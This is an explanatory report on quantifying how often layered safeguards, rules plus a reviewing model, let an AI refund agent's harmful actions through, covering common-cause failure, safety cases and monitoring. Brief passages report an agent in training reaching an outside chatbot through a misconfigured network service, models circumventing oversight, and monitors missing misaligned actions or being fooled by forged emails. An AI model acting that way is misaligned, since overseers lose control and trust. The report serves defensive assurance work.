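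Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found some evidence of negative covariance in real programs. They paired old human-written solutions from a programming contest site with solutions from 14 language models. In one task, about 43% of the human-written programs failed on each of a large group of test cases, compared with about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. Some human–AI pairs on this task failed together less often than independence would predict. The researchers call this rare, and pairs of AI-written programs did not achieve it. The tasks were also short contest problems, so although negative covariance can occur, the result doesn't show that the shop should expect it.

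### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have a simpler way to allow for shared causes. Part 6 of IEC 61508 describes the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels. A channel here is one complete protective path, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve. For two channels with the same pfd,

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × pfd)² + β × pfd.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared causes. If each of the two channels has a pfd of 0.01 and β is 5%, separate failures contribute 0.00009 and shared causes contribute 0.0005, for a total of about 0.0006. Multiplying the two pfds as if the channels were independent would give 0.0001. A third identical channel would help little, because it would reduce only the contribution from separate failures.

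Engineers estimate β by scoring the design and how people operate it, on points such as how far apart the channels are, whether they use different technology and how well the company trains its staff. The standard presents this as a method for hardware-related failures, such as overheating that damages two controllers in the same cabinet.

The method doesn't estimate shared design faults. A wrong refund limit affects every server that runs the rule, so β for that fault is 100%. Other software faults don't always make identical copies fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, on which two copies of the same software tolerated 82% of software-caused failures because the copies were in slightly different states at the time. Copies of a refund rule that compares an amount with a fixed limit don't differ in this way.

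No single β fits every pair of separately written programs. In the 1986 experiment, version 3 failed on 94 (97%) of the 97 inputs on which version 25 failed, but on none of the 260 on which version 24 failed. Versions 24 and 25 came from the same university and the same process, so a checklist about the project's precautions would have given both pairs the same β.

The shop could test its safeguards together instead of estimating β, but this becomes impractical for very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that two layers fail together on fewer than 1 demand in a million, it would need about three million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

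### Reviewing models with the same blind spots

Language models often make the same errors, so adding a second reviewing model may strengthen a stack less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to questions from public leaderboards. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so a second accurate model may correct fewer of the first one's errors than its own score suggests.

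*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

These figures don't translate directly into a pfd for two reviewers. A reviewer can only allow or block an action, so two reviewers that miss the same harmful action always give the same wrong answer. The shop needs to know how often this happens, and it can measure that by giving both models the same test cases. It can also block an action whenever either model objects, as with two runs of one model, instead of using a majority vote.

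A reviewer that shares a base model with the agent may also find the agent's explanation especially convincing when the agent is wrong, for example after a forged email has deceived it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of two systems that are wrong equally often, a model adopts more wrong answers from the one whose errors resemble its own. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which should reduce this risk, although the reviewer can still misjudge the action on its own.

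McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, argue that developers of AI guardrails should look for common-mode and common-cause failures, as engineers do for aircraft and other physical systems. Their main example is a proposed safety argument that relies on an AI adviser's judgement that another AI system is safe. They consider this argument prone to common-mode failure unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. Two nominally different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If developers adapt one base model to do both jobs, they need to investigate whether its weaknesses carry over to both.

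This is a good reason to examine how a reviewing model was built, but developers often can't, because many AI companies don't disclose their training data. The shop may know only that its two models have different names. Testing both models on the same harmful actions would then give better evidence of how different they are.

### Digital protection systems in US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced a similar problem with the digital systems that shut down a reactor or start its emergency cooling. These systems have several redundant channels, which often run the same software, so one design fault could disable them all. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to assume that such a fault has happened and analyze what would follow in each accident covered in the plant's safety report. They do not have to estimate the fault's probability, and they can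 use realistic assumptions in this analysis instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones they use elsewhere.

If the shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, or a different function that gives adequate protection. The applicant has to document why the same fault is unlikely to affect the backup. The backup can be ordinary equipment if its quality is good enough. Operators also need displays and manual controls in the main control room that do not depend on the protection computers. In 2023 the NRC broadened the policy so that applicants can also use risk estimates to justify other ways of dealing with a shared fault.

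The shop could apply the central idea by assuming that each shared part in its stack had failed, one at a time, and listing the harms that the remaining safeguards would still stop. If the configuration file had put both the rule and the model in log-only mode, a daily limit set at the payment provider would still cap the loss. Staff could also freeze refunds through the provider's website if they used a separate login.

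The exercise is least useful for finding a misunderstood requirement, because the people doing it may share the misunderstanding. Someone who helped build neither safeguard, such as the shop's accountant, could compare a month's refunds with the goods that customers returned. This would reveal duplicate refunds even if everyone who designed the safeguards believed that the payment provider rejected duplicates.

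## Calculating the failure probability of a mixed stack

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know what share of harmful actions will get past every safeguard. The owner can't safely multiply the rules' probability of failure on demand (pfd) by the reviewing model's, because the two may tend to miss the same actions and the shop doesn't know their covariance. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem when one of two safeguards is so simple that it might have no faults.

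Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so its target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor might reasonably believe it had no design faults, without being certain. Littlewood and Rushby express that doubt as a probability of imperfection, the assessor's degree of belief that the system would fail on at least one demand.

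### Why a rule needs a different number

A pfd suits the reviewing model because the model will certainly miss some harmful actions, and only the number is uncertain. A rule with fixed code and settings fails only if it has a fault that lets through something it should stop. If it has one, such as the bug that compares refund amounts as text, its failure rate depends on how often requests trigger the fault.

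The probability of imperfection doesn't depend on what people ask for, because it is the probability that a fault exists, not how often someone triggers it. Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it has no critical failures, even if it doesn't meet every detailed requirement. A rule that wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500 can still be perfect in this sense, because the mistake lets nothing harmful through.

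### Deriving the bound

Let p_A be the reviewing model's pfd and p_B the probability that the rules are imperfect. For now, consider only harmful actions that the rules are meant to stop. When the agent attempts one, there are four possibilities:

| Reviewing model | Rules | Can the action get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches it | Perfect | No |
| Catches it | Imperfect | No |
| Misses it | Perfect | No |
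| Misses it | Imperfect | Possibly |

Only the last row contributes to the stack's pfd:

P(stack fails) = P(stack fails | model misses, rules imperfect) × P(model misses and rules imperfect).

The first factor is hard to estimate because it depends on whether this particular action triggers the fault. Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, which assumes that imperfect rules fail every time the model does. This can only make the answer too high. The second factor is p_A × p_B if the two events are independent, so

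P(stack fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the independence with two urns. One urn holds every demand the system might meet, and its black balls are the demands on which the first safeguard fails. The other holds every program that the second safeguard's developers might have written, and its black balls are the faulty programs. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other. At the shop, an email that fools the model doesn't change whether somebody made a mistake in the rules months ago.

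This argument would not work with two pfds, because a difficult email can make both safeguards fail. It works here because a difficult email can't put a fault into the rules.

The independence holds only for given values of p_A and p_B, and in practice nobody knows either value exactly. If the shop's model misses many test emails, the shop may wonder whether it understood the fraud problem, and then it should trust its rules less too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that possible shared causes are the only sound reason for an assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B to be linked in this way, so they give those causes a separate term.

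### The refund agent in three steps

The reviewing model has a pfd of 0.05. Suppose the owner also puts the probability that the rules are imperfect at 0.1, counting possible mistakes in the code, the settings and the gateway. For harmful actions that the rules are meant to stop, the bound is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 20 for the model alone.

The second step allows for harmful actions that the rules were never written to stop. The 74% that Hong and colleagues found counts written requirements, so the shop needs its own estimate. Suppose it has added a daily cap and other rules, and together they cover 80% of harmful actions. Only the model stands in the way of the other 20%, so the figure becomes

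0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014.

Coverage needs a separate step because it is a matter of degree. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about monitors, which watch for a measurable sign of danger. The sign may match the danger well on one occasion and badly on another, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its rule exactly, so a proof that it was perfect would not have prevented the reset.

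The figure of 0.014 also depends on the assumption that the model misses 5% of both the covered and the uncovered actions. If it missed 10% of the uncovered actions and 3.75% of the covered ones, its overall pfd would still be 0.05, but the stack's pfd would rise to 0.023.

The third step adds doubts about anything that both safeguards rely on, such as the belief that the payment provider rejects duplicate refunds. Littlewood and Rushby call the probability of such a shared fault C and assume that, if it exists, the system fails on every demand. Their formula is

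P(stack fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates of the two probabilities, assuming no shared fault. With a 1% doubt, the shop gets

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.014 ≈ 0.024.

This calculation has the same form as the published formula, except that 0.014 replaces the product P_A × P_B. The replacement is needed because the shop's rules, unlike the paper's second channel, don't cover every demand. The 0.014 is 0.05 × 0.28, where 0.28 is the chance that a harmful action is either uncovered (0.2) or covered by rules that are faulty (0.8 × 0.1).

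Littlewood and Rushby illustrate a shared fault with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The one in use couldn't send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. One mistaken definition of a healthy computer therefore disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning.

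### What the 0.024 is made of

The 0.024 is an average over situations that would look very different to the shop:

| Situation | Probability | Harmful actions that get through, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| No shared fault, perfect rules | 89.1% | 1% |
| No shared fault, imperfect rules | 9.9% | 5% |
| Shared fault | 1% | 100% |

With 20 harmful actions a month, the shop would most likely miss about one every five months, but there is a small chance that it would miss all 20 every month. Reporting an expected failure rate of 2.4% would hide this, because none of the three situations has that rate.

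The shared doubt contributes 0.010 to the total, slightly more than the 0.0099 from uncovered actions. Possible faults in the rules contribute 0.004. The next table shows how the total changes if the shop halves one number and leaves the others unchanged.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Model's pfd from 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Shared doubt from 1% to 0.5% | 0.019 |
| Uncovered share from 20% to 10% | 0.019 |
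| Probability of imperfection from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.022 |

Halving the model's pfd helps most because it reduces two of the three terms, but it may also be the most expensive change. The shared doubt could be much cheaper to reduce, because an employee could send two identical refunds through the payment provider's test system and see whether it rejects the second. If this test removed the doubt entirely, the total would fall to 0.014. Even proving that the rules are perfect would only reduce the total to about 0.020.

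The assumption that a shared fault defeats the stack every time is deliberately pessimistic. If the provider accepts duplicates, the shop loses money only on duplicates. If duplicates make up a tenth of harmful actions, the total failure probability is about 0.015 instead of 0.024. But Littlewood and Rushby also use C to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs, so a shop that reduces C this way needs to be confident that it has found every shared cause.

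The paper's example has the same pattern. With C at 1 in 100,000, a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 and a probability of imperfection of 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. Better safeguards could therefore at most halve the bound unless C also fell. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 1 in 100,000 for shared faults, however good the evidence.

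A determined fraudster can raise p_A. If the fraudster has found a kind of email that always fools the model, p_A is 1 for those emails. The bound for covered actions then rises to 0.1, and uncovered actions always get through.

These figures don't include legitimate refunds that the stack blocks by mistake. Either safeguard can block a refund on its own, so their rates of wrongful blocks are added together instead of multiplied like their miss rates. If the model wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate refunds and the rules wrongly block 0.1%, the stack could wrongly block up to 0.5% of them.

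### A judgment without data

The 0.1 is the easiest number to dispute. The shop has one set of rules, which either has a serious fault or doesn't, and no test measures a probability of imperfection directly. Littlewood and Rushby say they chose a very conservative value for their example because there was "no experience" in assessing such probabilities when they wrote.

One reply is that the number can be a frequency. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on functional safety, interprets it as the chance that software of a given size and function, developed by given methods, is imperfect. If the shop had written 40 rules in the same way and later found serious faults in four, 0.1 would be a reasonable starting point, though too low if other faults remain undiscovered. For a long allowlist that nobody has reviewed, 0.1 is probably too low. Even among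 the strict web policies they checked, Google's researchers found an unsafe domain in about 42%.

The chapter also breaks the judgment into smaller ones about whether the tool that checked a proof is unsound and whether the specification is wrong or incomplete. Misunderstood requirements are counted in C, so the assessor should not count them again here. Experts can still disagree. The chapter's example uses 1 in 1,000, while Littlewood and Rushby used 1 in 100.

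Littlewood and Rushby also reply that engineers already make this judgment without naming it. In their view, the reviews and tests behind aircraft software are best understood as evidence that the software may be perfect, and its good record supports that judgment. This is a fair defense of aviation practice, but it offers little to a team that has done no comparable reviews or tests.

Long periods without failure are weaker evidence of perfection than they seem. Zhao and colleagues report that, if an assessor starts with only limited beliefs about the software, even an endless series of clean tests might not increase confidence in its perfection. A very small failure rate would explain the same results. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd below some tiny value ε. A reactor might need its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, so a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would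 give it a 99% chance of never failing. The bound becomes

P(stack fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that the rules are not quasi-perfect.

Suppose the shop expects about 400 covered demands before it next rewrites its rules. Setting ε at 1 in 40,000 gives the same 99% chance and adds only about 0.00002 to the bound of 0.005. The shop could test this claim with 95% confidence by running about 120,000 tests in a row without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, the tests would take under four hours, and a program can easily generate the refund amounts. But the claim again depends on a pattern of use, which a fraudster can change.

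Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. Zhao and colleagues build on a 2013 result by Littlewood and Povyakalo. Littlewood and Rushby sum up that result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the shop is 95% sure that p_A is below 0.08 and 90% sure that p_B is below 0.1, it can be at least 85% sure that the stack's pfd for covered actions is below 0.008. This holds even if the two beliefs are linked.

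For the shop, the objection matters less than it first appears. Raising the probability of imperfection from 0.01 to 0.3 raises the final figure only from 0.020 to 0.032. The result is more sensitive to the shared doubt, which is also a judgment. Raising that from 0.1% to 5% raises the final figure from 0.015 to 0.063.

### Rules that rely on a model's judgment

The calculation treats the rules and the model as separate, but some products combine them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), a gateway policy can use the results of classifiers, which are AI models that look for prompt injection, harmful content or sensitive information. Classmethod's technical blog post *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that the customer writes the threshold as a Cedar rule. The gateway then calls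 the classifier and allows or denies the request.

This lets rules cover things that ordinary code can't check. AWS's *policy schema constraints* explains that a normal policy condition can use only a tool's inputs, while one with a classifier can also use the tool's output. The shop could block any email that scores 0.5 or more for personal information. But if the classifier gives an oddly formatted home address a score of 0.3, the code will correctly find that 0.3 is below 0.5 and let the email through, because the rule relies on the classifier's score being accurate.

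Such a rule needs a pfd because its classifier will certainly miss something. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful emails and the reviewing model misses 5%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.005, but 5% of harmful emails would get through if the classifier missed every email that the reviewing model missed. The same product was an upper bound in the first step for the refund agent because 0.1 was the probability that the rules contained any fault. Here 0.1 is the classifier's overall miss rate, and the classifier may miss a larger share of the emails that fool the reviewing model.

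Ray proves that the information available to a set of rules limits how well they can trade off misses against wrongful blocks, however the rules are designed or combined, so a cleverer rule can't make up for a poor score. Adding information can improve the trade-off. For example, a safeguard could check whether the recipient is the customer whose address is in the email.

### Bounding a rule without assuming independence

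*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates the highest risk such a rule could carry, however its inputs depend on each other. In its example, an agent removes private details from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outsider. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is sensitive and a 20% chance that B is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Private data leaks if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

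If all three events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

In the worst case, the redaction fails only on sensitive files, so the first route has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.09. The two routes also never happen together, so their probabilities add to 0.3. If a rule blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, the agent could send the file under the first calculation but not the second. The same method gives the right answer for a redaction tool that runs twice on one file and, like the steady reviewing model, misses the same detail both times.

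The method also keeps information that a separate threshold for each score would discard. Suppose two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing company secrets. A rule that checks each message against a 50% limit allows both, but the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two are independent and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

Calculating the worst case exactly means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This is much faster, and they prove that the result is never below the true worst case. They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs. The method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98% of the runs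 it blocked were over the limit. A method that assumed the facts were independent caught only 60% to 70% of the risky command sequences. They generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and compared the results with calculated risks, so the tests show that the approximation is close, but they don't show how many real leaks it would prevent.

The method assumes nothing about how failures depend on each other unless someone adds an assumption, such as that two classifiers tend to fail together. It does assume that the individual error rates are right, so engineers have to measure them on representative data, and attackers must not be able to change them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not check whether attackers can change the rates, which is hard to prevent when fraudsters write the emails that a shop's classifier reads.

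A worst-case bound is also less useful for long tasks, because it grows with each step. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a leak and nothing more is known, the bound on the probability of at least one leak is 100%. If the steps were independent, that probability would be 64%. An organization that blocked every task with a high bound would block nearly all long tasks.

### Three layers that must all hold

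*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) proposes building the whole stack around probabilities. Each layer has a contract stating that if its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with a specified probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks that its plan fits the caregiver's request and the home's policies. The second uses sensor data to check that the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can do all of this, because the information needed becomes available at different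 times. They also note that a deterministic check can approve a bad plan, so it needs a failure probability like any other check.

The arithmetic differs from the shop's because all three guarantees must hold. At the shop, either safeguard can stop a bad refund. For the robot, a failure in any layer makes the run unsafe:

P(safe) = P(first holds) × P(second holds | first holds) × P(third holds | first two hold).

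Suppose three layers have illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If they are independent, the probability that all three succeed is 0.787. Without any assumption about dependence, it is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If the first layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, the success probabilities of the later two layers might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, giving 0.857.

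Correlated failures are the main difficulty. If one language model supports several layers, a single weakness can make them fail together, and nobody yet knows how to estimate how often. It is also easy to misjudge whether correlation helps or hurts. If each layer's failure probability stays fixed, overlapping failures make the robot safer, because the same number of failures falls on fewer runs. If every failure of the better layers coincided with a failure of the worst one, 90% of runs would be safe. At the shop, however, overlap lets more harmful actions through.

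Bensalem and colleagues are inconsistent about how correlated failures affect risk. In their main text, they say that assuming independence gives too pessimistic a result when failures are positively correlated, which is right for this design. In an appendix, they say that the true risk increases with the rate of joint failure, which would be true only if the layers also failed more often individually. They also present 0.830 as a lower bound, although the exact figure for the same inputs is 0.826. Their formula adds the probabilities of paired failures to the guaranteed minimum but leaves out the cases in which all three layers fail, so it can overstate safety.

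Bensalem and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. One is to use different language models in different layers, although these may share training data. The other is to base the physical controls on a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model. Estimating the probabilities is hard even for one layer, because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, and the usual statistical methods assume independent samples. They therefore present their formulas as targets for certification, not as certificates ready for use.

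## How to state an assurance claim for a mixed stack

The shop's owner now has an estimate that about 2.4% of harmful actions will get past the safeguards. An insurer who hears only that number can't tell that it depends on one test of the reviewing model and several judgments about the rules. An assurance claim has to include those conditions, but safety engineers disagree about how to write one. IEC 61508 keeps calculated failure rates apart from judgments about design. Some researchers combine the rates and judgments into a single probability, and others write an argument that includes the reasons it might be wrong.

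### A rate for hardware and a grade for design

Under IEC 61508, the shop would state a calculated failure rate for its hardware. For its software, it would state a systematic capability, which is the standard's grade for careful development. The two are stated separately because the standards committee considered systematic failures generally unquantifiable, and because a combined figure could let good hardware hide bad design. For example, the shop's gateway might run 99.99% of the time, but that wouldn't help if somebody had typed $5,000 instead of $500.

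For the shop, though, a claim in this form would contain almost nothing. The hardware rate would cover only server breakdowns, and neither safeguard has a systematic capability. The claim would omit the model's measured miss rate, because that is neither a hardware failure rate nor a grade for development work.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety integrity levels with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which look similar. They think shared industry standards behind such levels could be useful, although engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. The comparison is loose because an integrity level specifies how reliable a protective function has to be, while the companies' levels mainly describe what a model can do and which protections it needs as a result. A company could therefore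 install all the required protections without knowing how often they fail.

### One probability with a stated confidence

The shop reached its 2.4% with Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for two safeguards, which treats doubt about design as a probability. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how testing can build on a judgment of that probability.

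With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another n, but engineers with good reasons to trust the design can expect about 10n hours without a failure. Their method is called conservative Bayesian inference because they assume the worst about whatever they don't know.

Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. An aircraft type needs about a billion hours without a catastrophic failure over its whole life, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. About 10,000 hours of testing could support the claim for the first year, and that year's flying could then support the next claim.

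The same reasoning works for the shop's refund rules. Let θ be the probability that the rules are perfect, n the number of random tests they have passed without a failure, and m the number of harmful requests still to come. If imperfect rules fail on a share q of these requests, the probability that the rules stop all m is

P = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody knows q, so the shop should use whichever value gives the lowest P. The table shows that lowest P for the next 200 harmful requests that the rules should stop, about a year's worth. It compares an owner who puts θ at 0.9, as before, with a more skeptical one who puts it at 0.5.

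| Clean random tests | Lowest P if θ = 0.9 | Lowest P if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 60% |
| 200 | 97% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 97% |

After 20 tests, the result still mostly reflects the owner's initial judgment. After 2,000, which would take a few minutes, the two owners nearly agree. A claim should therefore give both the initial judgment and the number of tests, since 93% could come from good evidence or from an optimistic owner. All these figures assume that future requests resemble the tests.

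The method doesn't extend to the reviewing model, because nobody can give good reasons to believe that a trained network has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with AI components may be ineligible for the method. The shop can still combine its judgments about the rules with the model's measured miss rate.

However, a combined figure does not show how much the shop trusts its model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance claims that range from giving AI components no credit to relying on them fully. If the shop gives its reviewing model no credit, it must assume that every harmful action the rules don't cover gets through, which raises the estimate from 2.4% to about 29%. An insurer should see both figures, because the model is the part that a clever fraudster is most likely to fool.

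### An argument that includes its own doubts

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Feakins and colleagues, who quote this definition, say the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim in the argument to its support.

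Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety. In their version, Assurance 2.0, a strong argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could overturn its conclusion. Reviewers test the argument by looking for such doubts, often called defeaters. At the shop, one defeater would be that the payment provider might accept duplicate refunds.

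Bloomfield and Rushby also divide the work of assurance into four tasks, each of which would catch a different fault at the shop:

- Validating the requirements means asking whether they would prevent the harm. A limit on each refund doesn't prevent many small wrongful ones.
- Checking intent means comparing the detailed specification with the requirements. A rule that compares only the number would treat 500 pounds as $500.
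- Checking correctness means comparing the code with the specification. The code that compares amounts as text would fail here.
- Checking "innocuity" means making sure that anything the requirements didn't call for is harmless. The forgotten connection to the payment provider would fail this check.

A team can easily overlook innocuity, because when it checks a rule it has little reason to examine a connection it thinks it no longer uses. Ariane 5, for example, was lost through a function the new rocket didn't need.

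A structured argument suits a mixed stack because each step can use its own kind of evidence, such as a code review for one step and the model's miss rate for another. Writing out the steps also reveals missing ones. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example for AI in which the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The shop would make the same mistake if it claimed that refunds were safe because its model had caught 190 of 200 harmful requests, without arguing that future fraud will resemble those 200.

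Their main criticism is that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly made once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing unacceptable. In established practice, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers test whether an aircraft engine can survive hitting a bird, but the case for the engine's safety also depends on decisions they made throughout its development.

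Established practice also requires engineers to identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest and record what remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation uses the test "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Taking the refund tool away at night would eliminate the shop's overnight risk, but the risk owner would still have to accept or reduce the risk during the day.

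Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI lacks the established standards that other industries derive their safety requirements from. Their example safety case takes its evidence from existing research, so it shows how to lay out an argument but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

An argument can also be well organized and still biased. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. That describes the ideal well, but a team that wants permission to release a product still has an incentive to collect the favorable evidence first. A reviewer who gains nothing from the release would be better placed to look for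 defeaters.

The structured argument is the best overall way to state the claim for a mixed stack, because it can include the other two approaches. The shop can present its evidence about the rules separately from its evidence about the model, as IEC 61508 would suggest, and give a combined probability along with the judgments behind it.

### How much of a claim OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its own models. It published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of new AI models makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. At the time, it was still working on a framework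 for these practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. By then, the company had introduced safety cases, meaning evidence-based safety arguments. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

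The document describes a mixed stack in which OpenAI combines alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

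The main performance figures in 日本時事新聞's account are times. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control becomes unavailable.

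A full claim should include such times, because they limit how long a detected problem can continue. But the 35 seconds begin with the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. They also don't measure how often monitoring misses a problem.

OpenAI has described one monitor's misses without giving numbers. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations with new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. The company judged all the missed actions low in severity. This is useful evidence that the safeguards improved, but a customer can't calculate a miss rate from these descriptions.

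OpenAI is clearer about which models its public risk process covers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the process to certain released models and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. This scope matters to anyone reading a claim because some of the incidents described above involved unreleased models.

Other parts of a claim are published in different documents. OpenAI publishes test results for its most advanced models in reports called system cards, and it discloses incidents where it considers disclosure possible and appropriate. In November, it began letting four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organizations could eventually supply independent miss rates. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase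 of embedded assessments* include publication terms, which will partly determine how much outsiders learn.

### A claim form

No standard prescribes how to word an assurance claim for a mixed stack of agent safeguards, so the form below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from safety or security engineering, and the last column shows which are new.

| Part | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
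| Harm and boundary | The harm, the system and the conditions of use | Hazard analysis, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, and Khlaaf's operating conditions |
| Reach | Which harmful actions go through the check, and how someone tested this | Complete mediation, from security engineering |
| Code | Evidence that the code follows the written rule | The correctness task of Bloomfield and Rushby |
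| Coverage | The share of harmful actions that the rules address, and known gaps | The requirements and intent tasks of Bloomfield and Rushby; stating a share is new |
| Settings | The values and modes in force, and the date of the last check | IEC 61508, which treats settings as software; the dated live check is new |
| Model | Its miss rate, interval, test conditions and attack effort | Ordinary statistics; a separate entry for attack effort is new |
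| Shared causes | What someone examined, and what nobody has ruled out | Common-cause analysis, as in nuclear plants |
| Expiry | Changes that void the claim | Safety cases that continue through a system's life; the fixed list of changes is new |
| Remaining doubt | The risk that is left, and who accepts it | Residual risk, and Littlewood and Rushby's probabilities |

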